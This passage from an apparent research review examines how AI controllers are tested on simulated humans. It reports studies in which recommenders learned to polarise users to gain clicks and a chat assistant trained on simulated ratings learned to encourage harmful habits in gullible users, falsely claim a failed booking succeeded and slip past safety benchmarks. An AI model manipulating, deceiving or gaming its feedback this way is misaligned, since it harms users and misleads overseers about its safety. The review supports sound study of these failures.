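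Learning about the machine did not always protect people. In the third experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine followed the rule m = Lh and gradually adjusted L to lower its own cost, without needing to estimate what the person wanted. In the simplified version, the person's best choice is h = 1/(1 + L²). Raising L from 1 to 2 lowers that choice from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the person's cost from 0.5 to 0.8, even though they make the best choice available each time. Real participants also moved to the point that was best for the machine and worse for them.

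The participants could not ignore the machine, whereas someone who stops trusting advice can ignore it. If people can't easily avoid a controller, testing it on a simulated human that learns quickly may therefore give false reassurance.

### Learning rates do not carry over between tasks

To run the trust example for real people, a developer needs their learning rates. It would be convenient to measure these once in a simple game and reuse them. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks in one session, and fitted a reinforcement-learning model to each. Learning rates after good and bad outcomes were separate parameters. The last column below puts the average rate for bad outcomes into the trust example:

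| Task | Rate after good outcomes | Rate after bad outcomes | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match butterflies to flowers, with unreliable feedback | 0.22 | 0 | Every time |
| Find the box with gold, which sometimes switches | 0.77 | 0.62 | Once |
| Match pictures to buttons, with reliable feedback | 0.07 | 0.03 | 16 times |

The same people would thus reject a bad adviser immediately or follow it forever, depending on which task supplied the number. Some of this difference comes from the models. The zero was fixed in the best-fitting model of the butterfly task, and the model of the button task had a separate working-memory component that could explain fast learning. But people also have good reason to learn at different speeds. When the gold can switch boxes without warning, recent outcomes deserve more weight. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders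 vs Control Individuals* (2022), a meta-analysis, notes that learning rates adjust to how changeable the environment is, and that a person's rate may not be stable over time.

Eckstein and colleagues found no evidence that people with high learning rates in one task had high rates in another. The randomness of people's choices was more consistent across tasks, though far from perfectly so. These findings give some support to Ghosal and colleagues' proposal to measure the randomness parameter β in a calibration task, but none to measuring the learning rate α the same way.

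Some people learn very slowly from bad outcomes, and a simulated human that always learns from them does not represent these people. In experiments reported in *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation* (2025), a significant proportion of people kept making choices that led to punishment, even after repeated punishment and explicit information about how to avoid it. They knew what they were choosing and believed it was the best way to earn points.

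### Is it reinforcement learning at all?

The update rule may also be wrong. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 people. In most of them, people learned by trial and error which of three buttons was correct for each picture, with two to six pictures to learn at once.

Each picture had two wrong buttons. Someone who learns from prediction errors should become less likely to press a wrong button each time it fails, so they should tend to avoid the one that has failed more often. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included this condition. Late in learning, people in two datasets were more likely to repeat their old mistake than to press the other wrong button.

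Collins explains this with two processes. Working memory stores recent outcomes quickly and accurately, but it holds little and soon forgets. A slower process resembles habit and strengthens whatever the person just did, whether or not it worked. In its simplest form, it replaces r with 1 in the update:

V ← V + α(1 − V)

In the trust example with α = 0.05, this rule would raise V from 0.8 to 0.88 after ten pieces of bad advice. Only working memory would lead the person to stop following the advice, and someone with a lot on their mind might not remember that the last suggestion failed. This is an extrapolation, since Collins studied button presses, not advice, but it suggests that a reinforcement-learning model could overstate how well busy people protect themselves from bad advice.

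Collins also shows why researchers could mistake this mixture of working memory and habit for reinforcement learning. In simulations with two options, the habit process performed at chance on its own. When working memory contributed half of the decision, it steered choices towards the better option often enough for the habit process to strengthen that option, and the resulting behaviour looked like that of a reward learner. Other work supports parts of this account. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) notes that, besides his law about pleasant outcomes, Thorndike proposed a second law that people tend to repeat what they have done regardless of reward.

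Defenders of reinforcement-learning models have several replies, and Collins herself makes some of them. She accepts that other versions of reinforcement learning might explain the errors, and that reward learning might contribute more in other tasks. People's choices fit the standard account when researchers test them later, after working memory has faded. People also seem to learn from rewards when they would do better not to. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (2026) builds on experiments in which people credited rewards to the location or movement involved in a choice, although they knew these were irrelevant, and a habit that ignored outcomes would not produce that pattern.

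*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) searched for new models of how people choose repeatedly among four options. In the model it found, the latest reward replaced the value of the chosen option, as in working memory, while the values of the other options changed gradually with recent rewards.

The dispute matters less for human models like Gebhardt and colleagues', which use reinforcement learning only to compute a good policy. But a developer who counts on people to notice bad advice and stop following it is assuming something about how they learn. It would be prudent to repeat the test with one simulated person who learns slowly and another who keeps following the advice out of habit.

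## Controllers that change people's preferences

The learners in the previous section kept the same reward function even as their behaviour changed. But a recommender or chat assistant that people use every day may change the reward function itself. A simulation can't show this change if its human model has fixed preferences.

### Ten rounds of recommendations

Suppose a recommender shows a user one of two kinds of video, A or B, in each of ten rounds. At first the user values A at 1 and B at 0. Watching B three times changes this, and from then on the user values A at 0 and B at 2. The score of each recommender depends on which preferences the developer uses to calculate it:

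| Preferences used for scoring | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user starts with | 10 | 0 |
| Those the user holds in each round | 10 | 14 |
| Those the user ends up with | 10 | 20 |

In the middle row, the first three rounds of B bring nothing and the other seven bring 2 points each. Whether always showing B is worthless or the better choice depends on which preferences are used to judge it, and the points alone don't determine that. Most people would use the initial preferences if A is news and B is conspiracy videos, but many would use the later ones if A is celebrity gossip and B is chess lessons. The user may also have been able to enjoy B all along and only needed to discover it, in which case the recommender helped them. The user's choices would look the same whether the recommender changed their preferences or helped them discover what they liked.

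Suppose a developer tests recommenders on a simulated user who always values A at 1 and B at 0, with a pass mark of 6. A recommender that shows A seven times and then B three times scores 7 and passes. It also scores 7 with the real user, so the evaluation gap is zero. But the real user's preferences have changed by the end, and neither score measures that change.

The result is worse if the developer fits the model to recordings of users who have already changed. The simulated user then values B at 2 from the first round, so a controller that always shows B gets a perfect score of 20.

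### A decision process with changing rewards

The standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem, called a Markov decision process, has a single reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person. Each one, written θ, covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.
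- A, the actions the controller can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ.

In the ten-round example, the state records how many times the user has watched B, and Θ has two members. The user switches from one to the other when they watch B for the third time.

Carroll and colleagues call such a process normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The ten-round example is ambiguous because the initial preferences favour always showing A and the later ones favour always showing B. Treating θ as part of the state in an ordinary decision process doesn't remove the ambiguity. The developer still has to assign one number to showing B to this user, and so has to choose whether to use the user's initial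 or later preferences to evaluate it.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a controller could maximise. Several refer to what would happen if the controller did nothing. In the last column below, doing nothing means showing no videos, which leaves the user's preferences unchanged.

| Objective | Preferences that score each round | Best choice in the example |
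|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds in that round | Always B |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Always B |
| Initial reward | Those the person holds at the start | Always A |
| Natural-shift reward | Those the person would have had without the controller | Always A |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held in that round, but the controller must not alter how they develop | Always A |
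| Myopic reward | Those held in that round, with no regard for later rounds | Always A |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and the controller must not leave any of them worse off than doing nothing | Either |

Real-time reward relies on the person living through each moment to judge it, and that person seems best placed to do so. But it also rewards any influence that makes a person easier to please, as long as the later gains exceed the initial loss. Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective. Final reward gives the controller even more freedom, because it ignores the person's earlier objections. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual training of chat assistants, in which people judge an answer after reading it, so an assistant can gain by flattering the judges or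 hiding information from them.

Initial reward can lock people into their old preferences, although it seems to remove the incentive to change anyone. If a therapy chatbot learns what a client wants while he endorses unhealthy habits of thought, it will keep encouraging those habits, even if he would have come to question them. This objective can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he is.

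Natural-shift reward avoids some of the lock-in because it allows for changes that would have happened anyway. However, it gives the controller no credit for helping someone develop further than they would have alone, and it doesn't solve the poet's problem. The constrained objective rules out all influence on preferences, so in most of the paper's examples the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. Under this constraint, a tutor may be unable to teach much, because it must not affect what its pupils enjoy.

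Privileged reward requires the designer to pick which preferences the controller should satisfy. It works well if the designer picks the right ones, but the controller may still change the person to satisfy them.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective, ParetoUD, themselves. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, the controller may choose any that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. Carroll and colleagues mainly worry that the objective is too cautious, since doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies.

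In the ten-round example, however, it isn't cautious enough to rule out either recommender. Showing nothing scores 0 by both sets of preferences. Always showing A scores 10 by the initial preferences and 0 by the later ones, and always showing B scores 0 and 20, so neither scores worse than showing nothing. But if the user would have watched A without a recommender, doing nothing scores 10 by the initial preferences, and only always showing A qualifies. The result therefore depends on what people would do without the controller, which a developer may not know.

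None of the eight objectives works in every case, even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the controller knows all of the person's possible preferences and how they change. The formalism also cannot directly express preferences about preferences, such as a wish to start enjoying exercise.

### How far ahead the controller looks

A controller that maximises real-time reward changes people only if it plans far enough ahead to benefit. In the ten-round example, always showing B earns 4 points in the first five rounds, while always showing A earns 5. The totals are equal after six rounds, and B leads from the seventh. A test that stops after five rounds would not show that changing the user increases total reward.

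The controller's discount factor has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, always showing B gives a total discounted reward of 7.6 over ten rounds, while always showing A gives 6.5. With γ = 0.8, B gives 4.0 and A gives 4.5.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for processes with two reward functions, deterministic transitions and a change that cannot be reversed. If the average reward per round after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, changing the person is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon. In the example, the average is 2 after the change and 1 without it.

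Keeping controllers short-sighted would not prevent all harmful influence, because some of it is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes users distrust later recommendations. A controller that looks only one step ahead would choose it every time, while one that looks further ahead would account for the lost trust and avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

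### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard learning algorithm would learn to tamper with users' preferences. They define user tampering as possible when a recommender can change a user's preferences and gains reward by doing so. A trained recommender exploits this possibility if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. A developer could therefore use fixed-preference human models to test for tampering, by training one recommender on simulated users whose preferences can change and another on users whose preferences are fixed, then comparing the two policies.

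In the simulation, a Q-learning recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point per click. It observes how many articles from each source it has recommended and how many of them the user clicked on, but not the user's preferences. There are five users, each with a probability of clicking on each kind of article:

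| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the model multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that is greater than 1 on average, capping the probability at 0.75. The same rule applies to right-wing users who see left-wing articles, raising their probability of clicking on right-wing ones. The rule is based on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

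Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong left user only left-wing articles would bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Showing seven right-wing articles first would raise the probability of a click on a left-wing article from 0.4 to the maximum. Those seven would bring 0.7 clicks and the 23 left-wing articles after them about 17, for a total of about 18. A recommender that knew the user's leanings would therefore get more clicks by first showing articles that annoy the user.

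The trained recommender had no information about them, and it developed a three-phase policy. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it returned to left-wing ones. It did the opposite with right-wing users. It did not tamper with the centrist user, and it used the same three phases on users who were not part of its training.

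Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender algorithm with a simple baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the source that has done best. The baseline earned similar rewards, yet the algorithm learned to tamper with users each time they retrained it. They conclude that a recommender can do about as well without exploiting users. The comparison is imperfect, though, because about a third of the baseline's random recommendations to a left-wing user are right-wing articles, so it also polarises people a little by accident.

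### Estimating and penalising the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict how a recommender will change users' preferences before it is released. The method trains a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what those users chose. At each step, the network estimates the user's current preferences, and a choice rule turns the estimate into a prediction of the next choice. To test a new recommender, the developer lets it choose what to show, samples a choice from the prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. The simulated user's preferences can then change in response to the new recommender.

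The method needs a standard for deciding which changes to users' preferences are acceptable. The researchers use two rough ones: the preferences users start with, and the "natural" preferences they would develop if a recommender showed them content at random. They then train a recommender to maximise the sum of three engagement scores, based on users' current, initial and natural preferences. Content that appeals to users only because the recommender has changed their preferences scores poorly on the last two.

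They tested this on simulated users who make Boltzmann choices and whose preferences drift towards those that are convenient given what they expect to see. Users became more predictable in some regions of the preference space, and a recommender could get more engagement there. The table shows the average scores of four recommenders over ten steps. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

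| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by pushing users' preferences into one small region. What users watched had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The penalised recommender has the best sum, as expected, because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum. The penalty would also discourage a welcome change, such as a new love of jazz that random recommendations wouldn't have produced.

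Those scores come from the simulated users' true preferences, which a developer would not have. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with the network's estimates, and also trained recommenders on the network instead of on the simulated users themselves. The difference between the estimated sum and the true one is an evaluation gap:

| Long-term recommender | Estimated sum | True sum | Gap |
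|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the users | 8.91 | 6.33 | +2.58 |
| No penalty, trained on the network | 7.17 | 3.36 | +3.81 |
| With penalty, trained on the users | 14.87 | 16.05 | −1.18 |
| With penalty, trained on the network | 15.15 | 15.52 | −0.37 |

The estimates rank the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, so they are good enough for choosing between the two kinds. But they are too high for the manipulative recommenders, especially the one trained on the network. With a pass mark of 7, both manipulative recommenders would wrongly pass. The network overestimated how well they score on users' initial and natural preferences, as one would expect if it underestimated how far they shift people's preferences.

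### Chat assistants trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, published at ICLR 2025) studied the same incentive in language models. Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, so it is tempting to train assistants on them. In the experiment, a second language model played the user and, in that role, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the assistant on both groups, and repeated the process with new conversations.

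The main assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to avoid harmful replies. The conversations lasted one or two turns and came in four kinds:

| Situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|
| A user tempted by drink, theft or violence talks to a therapy chatbot | To encourage the temptation |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
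| A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, all simulated users rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward honest advice and only a minority, whom they call gameable, reward encouragement. Notes on each user's background described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when gameable users made up only 2 per cent of the population, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly. According to the online summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the gameable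 users' share made almost no difference to how much harm they suffered. The researchers suggest that the number of such users in the training data may matter more than their percentage. If so, a large service could have enough of them for the assistant to learn this behaviour, even if they were very rare.

The assistant could learn to target gameable users without being told they were gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned to target the gameable users even faster. When the opening messages were identical, it had to tell users apart during the conversation and often made mistakes. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others.

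A test can easily miss behaviour that targets so few users. Williams and colleagues ran standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, and the assistant trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored the same as before training. The benchmark questions presumably lacked the cues that trigger the behaviour. A test with 100 simulated users drawn at random from this population would have a 13 per cent chance of including no gameable users. Including them doesn't help if replies are judged by the users' own ratings, because gameable users rate the harmful replies highly.

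The remedies the researchers tried only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores, so the assistant looked safer than it was. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about the failed booking. However, the assistant learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, and the second model often failed to flag this tactic as harmful.

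Williams and colleagues call the assistant's behaviour feedback gaming because it exploits flaws in how people give ratings and doesn't alter their values, so the experiment is not strictly about preference change. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where deeper influence might be possible, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The lesson for testing is similar for feedback gaming and preference change, since a controller can raise its score by influencing the person who supplies it.

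### Invented preferences and real people

All three experiments are open to the objection that the researchers built in the weakness the controller exploited. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote into their model the rule that opposing articles polarise people. Carroll and colleagues say they chose their recommendation experiment so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. In the chat experiment, the booking tool always fails, and users who try something harmful go on to enjoy it.

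Williams and colleagues reply that they want to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not how often it does. They add that only a small minority of real users would have to resemble the simulated ones, because a controller can learn to single that minority out. The reply is fair but limited. The researchers built the weakness into the simulated users, but the controllers learned how to exploit it through training. The political recommender, for example, learned to annoy people first without being instructed to. The experiments therefore support the claim that if people's preferences or ratings can move in these ways, a controller can learn to move them through ordinary training. They don't establish whether, or how much, real people's preferences move.

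Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which changing what real people saw affected their moods, beliefs and preferences, though in 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead people into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. This supports the idea of feedback gaming, but it doesn't show lasting changes in people's preferences. Repeating the therapy experiment with real users would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

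Invented preferences are also more useful for exposing a problem in a controller than for showing that it has none. The political recommender did not tamper with the centrist's preferences because the polarisation rule applies only to left-wing and right-wing users. A developer who tested it only on simulated centrists would find no tampering, but could not conclude anything about real centrists, who might be open to influence in ways that the simulation leaves out.

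## Controllers fitted to one human model

The controllers in the previous section exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately given their simulated users, but a controller can also exploit unintended ones. Every human model contains errors, and some of them make a controller look better than it is. A developer who searches for the controller with the highest simulated score is therefore partly selecting for controllers that benefit from those errors.

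### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a developer tests 20 thermostat controllers in a simulator, and each would score exactly 70 with real people. Errors in the simulator's human model make some controllers' scores too high and others' too low. These scoring errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the highest simulated score is on average about 79, which is 9 points too high.

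The overstatement grows with the number of controllers the developer compares:

| Controllers compared | Average overstatement of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 |

The simulator in this example is right on average, and the bias comes only from choosing the controller that scores best in simulation. Longer simulations don't remove this bias or any other evaluation gap.

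Choosing by simulated score is still worthwhile if the controllers really differ. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 5, the winner of 20 scores about 13 points above average in simulation, but its true score is 6.6 points above average. The developer gets a good controller but expects twice the improvement that people will experience.

The developer could score the winner again on a second human model. The new score is right on average if the two models' errors are unrelated, but it is still 7.5 points too high if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Two models fitted to the same recordings, or based on the same theory, probably share many errors, so the second score may correct very little unless the developer also uses data from real people.

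Training makes the problem worse, because a learning algorithm tries many policies and moves towards those that score well, including any that do so only because the human model is wrong. Suppose a simulated occupant always waits 15 minutes before touching the dial, though real people sometimes act sooner. The error hardly matters for an ordinary thermostat, which rarely lets the room get cold. But a controller trained with this occupant can learn to switch off the heating for 14 minutes at a time, all evening, and never receive a correction.

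### Cooks trained with copies of themselves

An early study of this problem, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The team earns 20 points by putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook and serving it in a dish. The study tested whether an artificial cook that had worked only with other artificial cooks could work with a person.

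Training agents against copies of themselves had produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues explain why that success need not carry over to cooperation. In one of their small examples, a machine in a competitive game assumes a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the machine assumes a perfect partner and chooses the branch that could bring 8 points, but the human's mistake leaves both with 1.

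For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and split the recordings in half. They trained a neural network on each half to imitate what people did. One network served as the human model for training, and they kept the other back for testing. They then compared these artificial cooks:

| Artificial cook | Partner in training |
|---|---|
| Self-play | A copy of itself |
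| Population | A group of artificial cooks that trained together |
| Human-aware | The first imitation network |
| Imitator | None, since it is the first imitation network |
| "Gold standard" | The second imitation network, also used in the test |

The self-play and population cooks scored very well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the held-out human model they struggled to match even the imitator. The human-aware cook did better than both and came closer to the gold standard, which had trained with the model used in the test. A developer who used one human model for both training and testing would see only the gold-standard score and would overestimate how well the controller works with anyone else.

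The researchers also tested a planner that computes nearly optimal actions for a given human model. It did well when it planned with the same model it was tested with. When it planned with the other imitation network, it could do much worse because the two cooks got stuck. The two networks behaved differently because they had learned from separate halves of the recordings, so a plan that relies on every detail of one can fail with the other.

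With real people, the human-aware cook scored higher than the self-play and population cooks in most kitchens, and significantly higher in some of them. The simulated test had predicted this general pattern, but the differences were smaller with people. The human model also predicted real players much less accurately than it predicted the held-out network.

The held-out network was an imperfect stand-in for a person in other ways. In two of the five kitchens, the imitation networks did much worse than people when paired with copies of themselves. They sometimes repeated a useless action, such as walking into each other, until a rule written by the researchers made them move at random. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how such networks and people in recorded games divided the cooking and serving in three of the kitchens. People divided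 the work in ways that the networks never did, so scores with these networks are an incomplete way to compare training methods.

### Eight human models for one assistant

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared human models by how helpful the assistants trained with them were. In their task, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a game about placing and breaking blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many for the assistant to check one by one. The person and the assistant share a score, which rises by one point for each correct action and falls by one for each wrong one.

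AssistanceZero trains the assistant's neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next action. A search algorithm uses these predictions to compare the likely results of different moves. The network learns from working with a simulated human, so it interprets a real person's actions as if the simulated human had taken them. If the simulated human never misplaces a block, for example, the assistant may treat a real person's mistake as part of the plan and copy it.

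The researchers built eight human models of three kinds:

- Two learned to build by maximising reward. One used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a setting that approximates the Boltzmann rule. The other used AlphaZero, a method known for playing chess and Go.
- Three imitated people. The data came from 18 sessions in which five people built houses, half of them alone and half with an experienced player's help. One model learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both.
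- Three combined the two approaches, using a method called piKL. They search for rewarding actions but stay close to what one of the imitation models would do.

To measure how well each model predicted people, the researchers used cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action a person actually took. Lower is better. They also let each model build 1,000 houses alone and compared its progress with that of real people. The table shows four of the eight models:

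| Human model | Cross-entropy for people building alone | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| Combined, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

If these are natural logarithms, the imitation model typically gave a person's next action a probability of about 15 per cent, and the PPO model about 1 in 200,000. Both reward-based models also built much faster than people. The imitation model predicted single actions best but built only half as much as people in ten minutes, probably because its small errors added up. The combined model predicted actions almost as well and built at nearly the human pace. A developer who looked only at prediction accuracy would have chosen the imitation model, despite its slow building.

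The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the combined models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. Testing with all eight models is harder than testing each assistant only with the model used to train it. But six of the eight models were trained on the same 18 sessions, so they may contain the same errors about human behaviour, which none of these tests would show.

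For the final comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with the combined model of all sessions. With that same model as the simulated human, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the human's actions per house from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the experienced human helper built only 3 per cent and saved the simulated human about four actions.

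Sixteen people then built the same house once for practice, once alone, and once each with these two assistants and an expert human, in varying order. They did not know which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 for helpfulness, the other assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others itself.

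The study confirms that simulation ranked these two very different assistants correctly. It supports the choice of human model less directly, because the participants never worked with the assistants trained with the other seven models. The evidence that the combined model produces the most helpful assistant for people still comes only from simulation.

### Operators built from the controller's own assumptions

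A test is circular if the simulated human is built on the same assumptions as the controller. The controller then has to estimate a few unknown parameters, but it is never tested on a person who doesn't fit those assumptions. De Peuter and Kaski's tests with simulated travellers and shop managers had this limitation, and a recent simulation study shows how much it can matter.

*Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (Falcone, 2026) presents a controller for devices such as remote-controlled robot arms and prostheses. The controller is meant to make operators experience the device as part of their own body, which psychologists call embodiment. Some operators rely more on vision and others on the felt position of their limbs, so they need different feedback. The controller can't observe this preference or the embodiment directly, so it infers both from the operator's pupils,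 gaze and success at the task, and adjusts the device every five seconds.

The controller assumes five types of operator, from very visual to very dependent on limb position, and a particular formula for how well each setting suits each type. The synthetic operators in the main test belong to the same five types and follow the same formula, differing only in details such as how quickly they adapt and how noisy their signals are. On a scale from 0 to 2, average embodiment was 1.66 with the controller, compared with 0.76 with the best fixed setting. The controller's result was within 0.02 of what a controller that knew each operator's type could achieve.

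Falcone acknowledges that these results are "partly built into the design", and tests the controller on operators who depart from its assumptions. The table compares its gain over a fixed setting with the gain for matching operators in the same set of experiments:

| How the operators differ from the controller's assumptions | Gain with matching operators | Gain with these operators |
|---|---|---|
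| Their preference can lie anywhere between the five types | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| As above, and a different formula describes which settings suit them | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Feedback strength and fit add up instead of multiplying | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Their gaze does not reveal their preference | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Their preference reverses halfway through the session | 0.92 | 0.06 |

Some of these losses are not due to the controller. When preferences can take any value, more operators have preferences near the middle, where a fixed setting works well. Even a controller given each operator's best setting would have gained only 0.62. The losses in the last two rows are more serious. With the misleading gaze signal, the controller misclassified many operators as having no strong preference and kept the middle setting. A simple rule that did not use this signal, and changed the setting whenever signs of embodiment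 became rare, gained about 0.7.

The third row describes real people better than the main test does. An earlier study of 28 people found that such cues act independently, whereas the controller's model multiplies them. Falcone also notes that even the operators in these additional tests closely resemble the controller's model, and that none adapt to the controller's behaviour. The extra tests show several ways the controller can fail, but not how well it would work with a real operator.

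A rival controller in the same study shows how optimisation can exploit a proxy for what a person wants. It was designed only to keep the operator's pupils small, as a sign that the device's feedback matched what they expected. In the simulation, pupils widen when feedback conflicts with the operator's senses. The controller prevented this conflict by reducing the feedback, keeping it at the lowest level for 19 per cent of the session. Operators succeeded at their task 74 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent with the main controller.

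### Checking the controller against a fuller model

One way to avoid this circularity is to design a controller with a simple human model and test it with a more detailed one. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) proposes such a procedure for systems that people and machines control together. Its example is a car following another on a single-lane road. The driver chooses the acceleration, and the controller can accept this choice, warn the driver or brake.

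The detailed model is a simulated driver built in ACT-R, a general theory of human thinking in the form of a computer program. Its driver looks at the gap to the car ahead, recalls what to do and acts, in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. The procedure has four steps:

1. A learning algorithm presents the ACT-R driver with sequences of gaps and records the responses. From these it builds a much simpler driver. With four possible sizes of gap, the simple driver had 13 states and 52 transitions between them.
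2. A second program treats driving as a game between the controller and everything it can't control. It looks for a strategy that prevents a collision whatever the simple driver is able to do. If there is none, the developers give the controller more options or refine the simple driver.
3. The developers run the resulting controller with the full ACT-R driver.
4. If the controller fails, the simple driver was missing some relevant behaviour. The learning algorithm adds the failed run to its data, and the procedure starts again.

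Step 2 can prove that the controller is safe, which no number of simulated runs can do, but only for the simple driver. Suppose the simple driver always brakes when the gap is small, while the ACT-R driver occasionally takes too long to recall the right response. The proof would be correct, but the controller could still allow a crash with the ACT-R driver. Step 3 is meant to find this kind of mistake.

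Hajnorouzi and colleagues found a strategy for their example, and it behaved as intended in simulation. But they had not yet applied the full refinement loop, and they cannot guarantee that it would finish. The fuller model also corrects only the errors introduced by simplifying it. If ACT-R drivers never look at their phones, neither will the simple driver derived from them, and the controller will pass both tests without encountering a distracted driver.

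### Searching for people who make a robot fail

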